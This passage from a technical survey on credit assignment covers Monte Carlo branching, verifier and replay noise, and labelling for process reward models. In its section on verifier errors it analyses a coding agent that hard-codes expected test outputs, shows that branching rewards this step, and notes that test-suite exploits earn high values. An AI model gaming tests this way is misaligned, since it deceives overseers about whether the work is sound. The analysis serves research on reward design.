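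Where the alternatives differ in value, a few continuations can rank them almost as well as 16 can. In the two-agent chain, rankings from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 fresh ones, compared with 0.73 for rankings from another 16. These correlations exclude decision points where every alternative had the same estimated value, and all the workflows used small models to solve mathematics problems.

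### Neighbouring steps share an estimate

The credits of two consecutive steps both depend on the estimated value of the state between them, with opposite signs. If that estimate is too high by e, the earlier step's credit is too high by e and the later step's is too low by e. The errors in the two credits therefore have covariance −Var(e), and their correlation is −1/2 if all the state values have the same sampling variance.

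In the five-step example, the state between finding the function and changing its arguments has a true value of 0.55. Suppose that only three of nine continuations from there pass, as can easily happen by chance, giving an estimate of 0.33, while the neighbouring estimates are exact. Both steps' credits depend on this estimate, so finding the right function gets −0.17 instead of +0.05, and the harmful change gets −0.18 instead of −0.40. The error moves 0.22 of blame from the harmful step to the useful one. Their combined credit is still correct at −0.35, because the shared estimate cancels when the two credits are added.

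Overestimating the value between two steps makes the first step look more helpful and the second more harmful than they are, so a helpful step immediately followed by a harmful one may be an estimation error. The last step has a smaller error than the others because the final result is known, and only the value before the step has to be estimated.

The value estimate at the start of the session can also be biased. Jia and colleagues estimate the prompt's value by averaging the results of eight complete rollouts, including the one they are analysing. If that rollout failed and the true value is 0.5, the average is too low by 0.0625 in expectation, so the first segment's credit is too high by the same amount. In a successful rollout the bias has the opposite sign, and the two cancel over many rollouts.

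With this much error, separate credits for each step can be less accurate than a single score for all of them. Jia and colleagues proved that, for 0/1 rewards, separate estimates have a lower mean squared error than any shared score once K exceeds 0.5/H, where H is the average squared difference between the true credits and their mean. In the five-step example, the true credits are 0, +0.05, −0.40, 0 and −0.15, so H is 0.027 and separate estimates are guaranteed to be better with at least 19 continuations. Using the example's exact variances instead of the general bound lowers this minimum to 14. With nine continuations, dividing the total credit of −0.50 equally, at −0.10 per step, would on average be more accurate than estimating each step separately.

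A method with lower squared error does not necessarily train a better model, and Jia and colleagues do not claim that their theorem shows otherwise. Training combines many updates, so unbiased errors partly cancel, and in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments even a few continuations per state were enough to be useful. This averaging does not help a programmer who wants to know which step broke one particular session.

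### The largest of many estimates

Researchers often estimate the credit for every step in a session and then look at the most extreme estimate. Suppose a session has 50 steps that have no effect, and every state has a value near 0.5. With nine continuations per state, each estimated credit has a standard error of 0.24. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest of the 50 estimates is on average about 2.25 standard errors above zero, or 0.53. Someone who looked only at that step would conclude that it had raised the chance of success by about 53 percentage points.

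Neighbouring errors are negatively correlated, as shown above, so the independence assumption isn't exact, but the problem remains. Using 16 continuations per state reduces the expected maximum to 0.40, and using 256 reduces it to 0.10. In a session whose steps do have effects, the step with the highest estimate tends to have both a real effect and a positive error, so its estimate is still too high.

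Testing each step at the 5% level doesn't solve this, because 50 steps with no effect produce two or three false detections on average. The simple remedy is to run fresh continuations from before and after the selected step and report only the new estimate, because the luck that led to the step's selection doesn't affect the new runs.

Counts of segments whose estimated credit has an unexpected sign need the same caution. Using eight continuations per state, Jia and colleagues found positive credit for roughly 8% to 38% of segments in failed rollouts, and they interpret these segments as useful work that a single negative score would punish. Some surely are, but an unknown share of the count is noise, because a segment that has no effect and lies between two states of value 0.5 still gets a positive estimate 40% of the time.

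### Errors in the verifier

So far, the grades themselves have been correct. Suppose instead that the verifier passes a failed attempt with probability a and fails a successful one with probability b. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of a pass is:

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b are the same for every state, the constant a cancels when one estimated value is subtracted from another, and every difference shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b. With a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 20%, a true credit of 0.10 becomes 0.07. Detecting a credit of 0.07 takes about 800 continuations from each state, compared with 390 for 0.10. If a + b equals 1, the grades carry no information about success, and if it exceeds 1, the credits have the wrong sign.

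An experimenter who knows both rates can recover the true value as (m − a)/(1 − a − b). Dividing by 1 − a − b enlarges the credit and its sampling error by the same factor, so it corrects the scale but doesn't make small effects easier to detect.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used the same two-rate model to correct rewards during GRPO training. Both corrections they tested improved reasoning results with artificial and real verifier errors, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. They estimated the false-fail rate during training through an appeals process for rejected answers. Their experiments concern the rewards of whole rollouts, and the corrections rely on error rates that don't vary from step to step.

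That condition fails when a step changes how likely the verifier is to make a mistake. Suppose a coding agent writes a special case that returns the expected output for each test. Before this step, the true chance of a correct fix is 0.50 and the false-pass rate is 5%. Afterwards, the true chance is only 0.10, but 90% of the failed attempts pass the tests. With no false fails, the measured values are:

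- before the step: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.525
- after the step: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91

The step gets a credit of +0.385, although it lowered the chance of a correct fix by 0.40. Sampling more continuations would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong number. Training on this credit would make the model more likely to write special cases. The effect would be stronger than with a whole-rollout score, because branching assigns the credit to exactly the step that exploits the verifier.

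The opposite error makes harmless steps look damaging. For example, if an agent switches to an answer format that the checker often parses incorrectly, the switch gets a low estimated value even when the answers are just as good.

If each verifier defines its own quantity, as Zhang argues, then +0.385 is the correct effect on the chance of passing these tests, and is an error only when someone reads it as the effect on the quality of the fix. A similar problem arises when a different model completes the rollouts used to label steps. Sampling more continuations doesn't fix either problem.

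A judge model may also give the same attempt different grades. Chen and colleagues point out that this randomness adds to σ², so more continuations or repeated grading can average it out. Neither removes a mistake the judge makes consistently.

### Replay noise

The formulas above also leave out the rounding differences between re-feeding a prefix and resuming from its cache. Matteson measured how much these differences change credit estimates.

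The experiment worked with single tokens in solutions to GSM8K problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions. Matteson then chose tokens at which the model had been close to undecided, with its first choice less than about 2.7 times as likely as its second. At each of these low-margin tokens, the experiment compared the token in the solution with the best alternative by running K continuations after each and subtracting one success rate from the other. It repeated the whole measurement in three passes:

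1. The first exact pass resumed from the cache that the model had built while writing the original solution.
2. The second exact pass submitted the same requests again. Any disagreement with the first pass is the floor, the variation that exists without re-feeding.
3. The re-feed pass cleared the cache and processed the prefix again from its text.

Corresponding continuations used the same random seed in all three passes, so exact arithmetic would have given identical results. Among tokens with a non-zero estimate in at least one pass, Matteson counted how often the estimate's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from its sign in the first pass.

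| Model and setting | Tokens counted | Disagreement after re-feeding | Floor | Excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 4 | 636 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 8 | 490 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 16 | 239 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always the likeliest token, K = 1 | 189 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 26.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, trained with GRPO, K = 4 | 373 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 26.3 |
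| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 370 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, batch-invariant kernels, K = 4 | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement to a baseline of 9% to 23%. The re-feed pass can add tokens to the count by producing a non-zero estimate where both exact passes gave zero. When Matteson counted only tokens with a non-zero estimate in the first pass, the added disagreement fell to between 7 and 21 points.

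Most changes were between zero and a non-zero value. Credit switched between positive and negative at only 0.5% to 6.2% of tokens after re-feeding and at up to 5.9% between the exact passes. The average shift in the main setting was −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.006), which is consistent with no systematic bias.

With batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that fix the order of additions, all three passes gave identical estimates at all 395 tokens tested (last row of the table), which confirms the cause. Of those tokens, 106 had a non-zero estimate. This run covered ten problems with one model.

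Replay noise matters more when researchers use the estimates to select tokens. To imitate methods that look for "critical tokens", Matteson kept every token with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, then compared the selections from different passes. The overlap between two selections is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. In the main setting, it was 0.68 for the re-feed pass and the first exact pass, and 0.84 for the two exact passes. These overlaps were 0.34 and 0.63 with Phi-4-mini, and 0.90 and 0.96 with K = 16. Whenever two passes disagreed about a token, at least one of the two estimates was within 1/K of the threshold.

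Sampling error makes such selections unreliable even without rounding differences. If both tokens lead to success half the time and four continuations are sampled after each, the two measured success rates differ by 0.5 or more in 29% of cases.

Matteson's numbers come from runs with shared seeds. Most studies draw new random numbers each time, which makes two estimates disagree far more often. At a token with no effect and a success rate of 0.5, estimates from two fresh sets with K = 4 would differ in sign in 71% of the cases where either is non-zero. A rounding difference seems to act much like a change of seed. It leads to another sample from nearly the same distribution, so it probably adds little error to an estimate that already uses fresh seeds. Rounding differences matter most when an experimenter expects identical runs to match, or when the model always picks the most likely token,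 so there is no sampling to average over.

The study is also limited to one set of easy mathematics problems, models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, one version of one inference engine and at most 16 continuations. Matteson selected low-margin tokens, where small perturbations matter most, and a whole agent turn may behave differently. The passes always ran in the same order, and Matteson did not repeat the re-feed pass to measure how consistent its results are. Matteson also develops a tool for saving decoder states, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest, but the remedy he prefers is batch-invariant software made by others.

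### Which remedies reduce which errors

| Remedy | Sampling error | Inflated maximum | Consistent verifier error | Replay noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More continuations | Falls in proportion to 1/√K | Falls in the same proportion | No effect | Averages out if its mean is zero |
| Common random numbers | Falls if paired results are positively correlated | Falls with the sampling error | No effect | No effect, and replay noise can break the pairing |
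| Pooling steps or sessions | Falls | Falls | No effect | Averages out if its mean is zero |
| Fresh continuations for a selected step | No effect for the same K | Removes the inflation | No effect | No effect |
| Batch-invariant kernels | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removed in Matteson's test |
| Repeat-run floor | Measures it if the seeds are new | Exposes unstable selections | Does not detect it | Measures it if the seeds are the same |

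Common random numbers means giving paired continuations from two branches the same random draws. TRPO's vine variant already had this option. If the paired results have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard error as much as doubling K.

One way to share randomness between two branches of text is to add the same random number to a given token's log-probability in both, then have each branch pick the token with the highest total. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) analyses the covariance this creates between the results of two different models, for answers one token long. The benefit is less certain for long continuations, because sibling branches begin with different steps, and once their texts diverge, the same random numbers lead to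 unrelated words. Sharing the randomness of the environment, such as the order in which a simulated customer raises requests, may preserve more of the correlation. Matteson's experiment did not share randomness, since it used different seeds for the two tokens it compared.

An experimenter can get a more precise but less detailed estimate by pooling, either measuring several steps as one segment or averaging the credit of a type of step over many sessions. With nine continuations per state, the average over 200 separate sessions has a standard error of about 0.02, compared with 0.24 for a single session. But a step that is harmless on average, such as running only the test named in a bug report, may still have been the mistake in a particular session.

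A milder form of pooling shrinks noisy estimates towards zero. Jia and colleagues multiply each estimated credit Δ by Δ²/(Δ² + u), where u is an upper bound on its sampling variance. With eight continuations and 0/1 rewards, u is 0.0625, so an estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.014 and an estimate of −0.40 becomes −0.29. This suppresses credit that is probably noise, but it also shrinks the estimates of small real effects. The credits also no longer add up to the session's total.

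Another option is to mix a step's own estimate with the score of the whole rollout. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the squared error of such mixtures and finds that the step's own estimate should sometimes get more weight when the available actions differ more in value. Adjusting the number of continuations based on early results can also save compute, but Chen and colleagues' proof that their scores are unbiased applies only when that number is fixed in advance.

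Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches and reporting how much the results differ. Repeating them with the same seeds, as Matteson did, tests whether the software is reproducible. Repeating them with new seeds, or splitting one set of continuations in half as Chen and colleagues did, tests whether a ranking of steps would hold in another sample. Splitting requires no extra continuations, but each half is noisier than the full set. None of these checks will detect a verifier that consistently passes bad work, because the same error appears in both runs. Detecting it requires checking the verifier's grades separately, for instance by having people inspect a sample of passing and failing attempts from before and after a step.

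## Labelling steps to train a process reward model

Running continuations from every step of every new solution takes a lot of compute. With a process reward model (PRM), researchers do most of the computation once, when they label the steps of a fixed set of solutions and train the PRM to predict those labels.

PRMs have two common uses. In answer selection, also called best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the PRM picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores serve as rewards for individual steps. Some researchers also want a PRM to find the first mistake in a solution. Branching labels are least suited to this because they measure whether the completing model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct.

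### Math-Shepherd

Early PRMs learned from human labels. The best-known public set is PRM800K, for which annotators marked the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, replaced the annotators with a "completer", a model that finishes each prefix N times. They defined two labels for the last step of the prefix:

- The hard label is 1 if at least one of the N continuations reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
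- The soft label is the fraction of the N continuations that reach the correct answer.

The soft label is the Monte Carlo estimate of the state value after the step, with the completer as the policy. The PRM gives each step i a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy loss against the labels yᵢ:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

For a step labelled 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the score equals the success rate.

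To build the dataset, Wang and colleagues had models of 7 and 13 billion parameters each write 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. A 7-billion-parameter completer then finished each prefix of these solutions eight times. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The researchers trained on hard labels for convenience, since an ordinary language model can learn to output one of two special tokens.

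They tested answer selection with 256 solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. They compared this with majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and an outcome reward model, which gives each solution a single score. The results below are for MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd PRM |
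|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the PRM beat the outcome reward model by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

In reinforcement learning, step rewards from the PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with the outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring individual steps accounts for less than half of each gain. The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. Before training, selecting answers with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After training, it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority voting, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the PRM being too weak to supervise the improved model.

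### How hard labels go wrong

A hard label discards the success rate. If a fraction p of continuations succeeds, the probability that a step gets a label of 1 is:

P(label = 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Success rate p | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | >99% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | >99% | >99% |

If continuations from a step succeed 10% of the time, a hard label based on eight of them will be "good" 57% of the time. The label is wrong 43% of the time if the step is sound but leaves a difficult problem, and 57% of the time if the step is a mistake that the completer occasionally repairs. More continuations make the label more accurate for the sound step and less accurate for the mistake, because a hard label with unlimited continuations is 1 wherever success is possible.

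Wang and colleagues observed this decline when they compared automatic labels with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N grew, while soft labels moved closer to the human labels. PRMs trained on the two kinds still performed about equally well. The completer's labels were much worse when its training data left out the questions in the test.

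False zeros are especially harmful when researchers treat the first zero as the first error. If a sound solution passes through five consecutive states that each have a 10% success rate, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the five steps gets a zero and the labels wrongly place an error in the solution.

### OmegaPRM's binary search

Labelling every step also spends many continuations on steps that tell the PRM little. To train a PRM, it is enough to label a solution up to its first error, so Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, search for that error directly. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and runs k continuations from the midpoint:

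1. If any continuation succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half.
2. If none succeeds, it searches the first half.
3. It repeats this on the remaining part until only one step is left.

For a solution of M steps, the number of continuations grows as k log M instead of kM. Luo and colleagues divide solutions into about 16 pieces and run k = 8 continuations per test, so a search takes four tests and 32 continuations. Testing all 15 boundaries between pieces would take 120 continuations.

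The search assumes that success is possible from every state before the first error and impossible from every state after it. If the error is in piece 3 but the model recovers from the midpoint 10% of the time, the search has a 57% chance of discarding the half with the error and placing the error in a later piece. If the first half is sound but the rest is so difficult that only 10% of continuations succeed, the search has a 43% chance of searching the first half for an error that isn't there. Estimating soft labels at every boundary might reveal the drop at piece 3, but binary search never tests there once it has moved to the second half.

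Luo and colleagues reduce both risks by filtering problems. They attempt each problem 32 times and drop it if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This removes only the extremes, so a problem with a 3% success rate still has a 62% chance of passing.

OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations that it has already paid for. It stores them in a tree, in which each node is a prefix with its estimated success rate. A failed continuation from a node with some successes is a new wrong solution with a known good beginning, so the algorithm can search it for another first error. It prefers failures from states where the model usually succeeds, since these contain mistakes that the model should have avoided. The priority of a continuation is:

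priority = 0.5^(1 − v) × 0.9^(length / 500)

Here v is the estimated success rate at the branch point, and length is in tokens. A failed 500-token rollout has a priority of 0.83 if seven of eight continuations from its branch point succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. A separate bonus favours states that the search has visited less often.

With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many training examples as labelling every step did (15 million against 200,000). Binary search accounts for a factor of only about four at this solution length, so most of the increase presumably comes from reusing continuations. Examples from one tree share prefixes, which makes them less informative than the same number of independent examples. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found tree search inefficient at large scale because each search has to wait for the results of the previous one. It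 went back to labelling steps in order and stopping at the first zero, and reported comparable results.

Luo and colleagues emphasise that Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. Majority voting over 64 solutions reached 67.2% without the PRM, so weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on Math-Shepherd data added none.

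### Correctness, value and progress

A label can measure any of three properties of a step. Correctness is whether the step follows from what came before. Value is the policy's chance of success after the step. Progress, which earlier sections called credit, is how much the step changes that chance. The invented examples below show how far these properties can diverge.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success before | Value (chance after) | Progress |
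|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates an equation | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Finds the substitution that solves the problem | Yes | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Starts a valid proof that the model rarely finishes | Yes | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Makes a sign error that the model usually catches | No | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

With eight continuations, the sign error is almost certain to get a hard label of "good", while the valid proof has a 43% chance of getting "bad". Scoring by progress distinguishes the useful substitution from the restated equation, but it gives the valid proof the lowest score. Correctness is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution.

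Setlur and colleagues proposed in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) to reward both value and progress, and to measure progress under a separate "prover" policy. As Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, present it, the reward for a step a in state s is:

reward = Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

The first term is the step's value under the policy π, the second is its progress under the prover μ, and α sets the weight of progress. One possible prover makes n attempts with the same policy and keeps a correct one, if any. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an experimenter can calculate progress under this prover from the policy's success rates without more sampling.

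With n = 4, the substitution in the table raises the prover's chance from 0.34 to 0.94, a gain of 0.59 instead of 0.40. The sign error lowers that chance by only 0.0004, because four attempts almost always include a correct one with or without the error. Using this prover therefore gives more weight to steps that make a hard problem solvable and less to steps that barely matter. If n is very large, the prover succeeds from nearly every state and its progress is close to zero everywhere, so a stronger prover isn't always more informative.

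Xiong and colleagues use labels from branching to train StepWiser, a judge that reasons about a step in writing before giving a verdict. They first teach the policy to divide its own solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose. Splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, and longer chunks also mean fewer states to run continuations from. They then compare three ways to label a chunk as good:

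- Its estimated value is above zero, which is the hard label again.
- Its combined value and progress, from the formula above, is above zero.
- Its value divided by the value before it is above a chosen threshold.

A hard label will usually count both a chunk that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55% as good. The ratio is 5 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so it can separate them. The combined formula separates them only if α is large, since a value of 0.55 outweighs a small loss of progress.

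Xiong and colleagues train the judge by reinforcement learning with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. In one dataset, 70.2% of the hard labels were positive, and early versions of the judge scored well by answering "correct" most of the time. They therefore remove examples until the two labels are equally common.

StepWiser reports that its judge classifies steps more accurately than judges trained by supervised fine-tuning, and that it also improves search and the selection of training data. The paper argues that the labels are reliable because they come from unbiased value estimates. However, an estimate is no longer unbiased once it is thresholded, as the 10% example shows. Written reasoning may help the judge generalise, but the judge is still rewarded for agreeing with the label even when the label is wrong.

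### The Qwen team's comparison

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared branching with two other sources of labels. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Two of these contained the same 860,000 solutions, but one was labelled by running eight continuations per step and the other by a 72-billion-parameter judge model that read each step.

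In the answer-selection test, the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. In the error-finding test, it had to locate the first wrong step in each of ProcessBench's 3,400 human-labelled solutions, or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on error-free ones.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Answer selection, average | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K (easiest) | F1 on Omni-MATH (hardest) |
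|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Branching, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The rankings are almost reversed between the two tests. Branching with the Qwen data was best for selecting answers, while human labels were best for finding errors and used the least data. But answer selection was a weak test here, because all four PRMs scored within 1.6 points of each other and did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

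The results make sense if a PRM trained on branching labels has learned to predict value, the chance that a solution will succeed. This chance matters more than the validity of each step when picking a solution with the right final answer, but finding errors depends on step validity. Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues earlier reported that automatic labels beat PRM800K, but they used answer selection and so did not test whether the PRMs found mistakes.

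The difference is clearest for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for four of the other public PRMs they examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Such PRMs score solutions mostly by the final answer, much as an outcome reward model does.

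Problem difficulty determines how often the completer recovers or fails. On GSM8K, the completer seldom fails from a sound prefix, and branching labels beat both the judge's labels and the human ones. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on branching labels recognised only 54% of sound solutions as sound, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. False zeros on difficult but correct steps would produce this result.

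Value predictions also need a different rule for scoring a whole solution. If three consecutive states each have a 0.5 chance of success, multiplying the scores gives 0.125, although the chance at the last state is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on branching labels, while the product or minimum worked best for the other PRMs. The answer-selection results in the table use the product, so they may understate how well branching labels can work.

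The team then combined the two automatic methods through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if branching and the judge model place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. At a larger scale, filtering reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the filtered examples scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on answer selection, where it finally beat majority voting.

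Consensus filtering may also explain why studies disagree about hard and soft labels. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels classified steps more accurately, at 70.1% compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. Once a judge has removed many of the recoverable mistakes, a soft label of 0.3 on a correct step mostly penalises the step for being difficult.

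Performance fell as the number of successes required for a good label rose. If rollouts from a sound step succeed 10% of the time, requiring two successes out of eight instead of one would raise the chance of labelling the step bad from 43% to 81%.

Judges have improved quickly, which weakens the case for using branching to label steps. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when the team prompted it to find the errors. It beat every PRM they tested, including their own 72-billion-parameter one, which scored 78.3. A judge needs no continuations, but running a large reasoning model on every solution takes far more compute than running a small PRM.

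### Correcting the labels

#### SCAN

Ding and colleagues asked how much of the noise they could remove without a stronger judge. They ran eight continuations from each step of ProcessBench solutions and compared the first step from which no continuation reached the correct answer with the first error marked by human annotators. They called it under-estimation of the step's correctness if that step came before the marked error, and over-estimation if it came after.

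They related both errors to "self-confidence", the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which is the state value at the prompt. Under-estimation was concentrated in problems that the completer rarely solved. Over-estimation by the stronger Qwen model was concentrated in problems that it usually solved, because it repaired mistakes and the zero appeared a few steps later. Their method, SCAN, applies these findings in three ways:

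1. It keeps only problems that the completer solves often. Solutions with the right final answer count as fully correct without any further continuations, so the branching budget goes to solutions with wrong answers.
2. It uses soft labels for the two steps before the first zero, where the true error often is, and hard labels for earlier steps.
3. It divides each soft label by the completer's success rate on the problem, with a maximum of 1.

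For example, if the completer solves a problem 80% of the time from the start, a step after which it succeeds 20% of the time gets a label of 0.25. If it solved the problem only 20% of the time from the start, the same step would get a label of 1, since the success rate has not dropped. Dividing by the initial success rate makes the label less a measure of value and more a measure of progress since the start of the solution.

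Ding and colleagues measured the share of noisy examples on ProcessBench because their own training data has no human labels. SCAN reduced that share from 51.8% to 29.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama completer. A 1.5-billion-parameter completer produced the first 101,000 training examples in 174 GPU-hours. They report that SCAN uses 6% of the inference compute needed for ordinary branching labels.

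The PRM trained on these examples scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 59.1 for one trained on 197,000 examples from three completers and 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K. The improvement from 19.9 to 59.1 reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the untrained base model prompted to find errors, not a PRM trained on uncorrected labels. An experiment that combined branching labels with a judge model gives a closer comparison. With 100,000 training examples, the PRM scored 52.5 without SCAN's corrections and 60.8 with them.

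SCAN cannot fix solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, because it accepts them as correct. In a small check with 20 errors of each type, its PRM detected 15 calculation errors but only 10 conceptual errors and 9 logical errors.

#### Discounting later self-corrections

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses mistakes that the completer repairs. A judge model reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step under evaluation. If it does, that continuation counts as a failure for the step. For example, if three of eight continuations succeed, but all three do so only after correcting the step, the hard label changes from 1 to 0.

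This check can only turn successes into failures, so it cannot fix the label of a correct step after which every continuation failed. Xie and colleagues use the PRM itself to fix such labels. They train it on the corrected labels, have it score every step, and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. They do this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 0.1.

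They tested the first correction against human labels from PRM800K. Ordinary hard labels agreed with the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the solutions, compared with the 86% that Wang and colleagues found on 160 GSM8K steps. Adding a 7-billion-parameter judge raised agreement to 67–69%.

The PRM improved much more than the labels did. Trained on 128,000 solutions, it scored 30.4 on ProcessBench with ordinary hard labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. When it chose among eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%).

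Xie and colleagues justify the relabelling by assuming that, after the judge's corrections, a strong disagreement between the PRM's prediction and the label more likely reflects a wrong label than a wrong prediction. This assumption is not obviously true, since about a third of the corrected labels still conflict with human ones. The higher ProcessBench score suggests that the PRM's replacements helped on balance, but the same procedure could reinforce any mistake the PRM makes consistently.

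#### Remaining errors on hard problems

SCAN and the noise-aware method share a weakness that is not visible in the average scores. The table compares PRMs of the same size on Omni-MATH.

| PRM | ProcessBench F1, average | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected branching labels, Qwen data | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| SCAN, 197,000 examples | 59.1 | 37.8% | 53.1% |
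| Noise-aware training | 57.4 | 32.9% | 61.9% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Consensus filtering | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |

Both methods locate about three times as many errors as the PRM trained on uncorrected labels, and slightly more than the one trained on PRM800K. But they also report an error in 38% to 47% of sound solutions, compared with 14% for the PRM800K model. Their average scores are higher than that model's because of the easier problems. Only consensus filtering does well in both columns, and it depends on a 72-billion-parameter judge.

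### From mathematical solutions to agent sessions

These PRMs learned from mathematical solutions. Labelling an agent session this way would require a checkpoint after every turn. Sessions in the SWE-bench set-up mentioned earlier average 64 turns, so continuing eight times from each of the 63 intermediate states would take 504 continuations per session. Binary search would need only 48, but it assumes that the agent can't succeed after its first mistake. That seems less plausible for a coding agent than for a written proof, because a failing test often leads the agent to find and fix the mistake.

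The labels also change meaning for agent steps. A line of algebra is right or wrong whichever model continues from it, but opening an irrelevant file is neither, and mainly leaves the agent with fewer turns. A label based on value or progress may therefore suit many agent steps better than one based on correctness. Steps that exploit the test suite are one exception, because they get high values when the verifier passes them.

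## Sampled step values inside policy-gradient training

A process reward model can go out of date during reinforcement learning, as Math-Shepherd's did once the policy improved. VinePPO avoids this by replacing PPO's value network (the critic) with step values that it resamples in every training round.

### What the value network does in PPO

PPO follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the expected reward fastest:

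g = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

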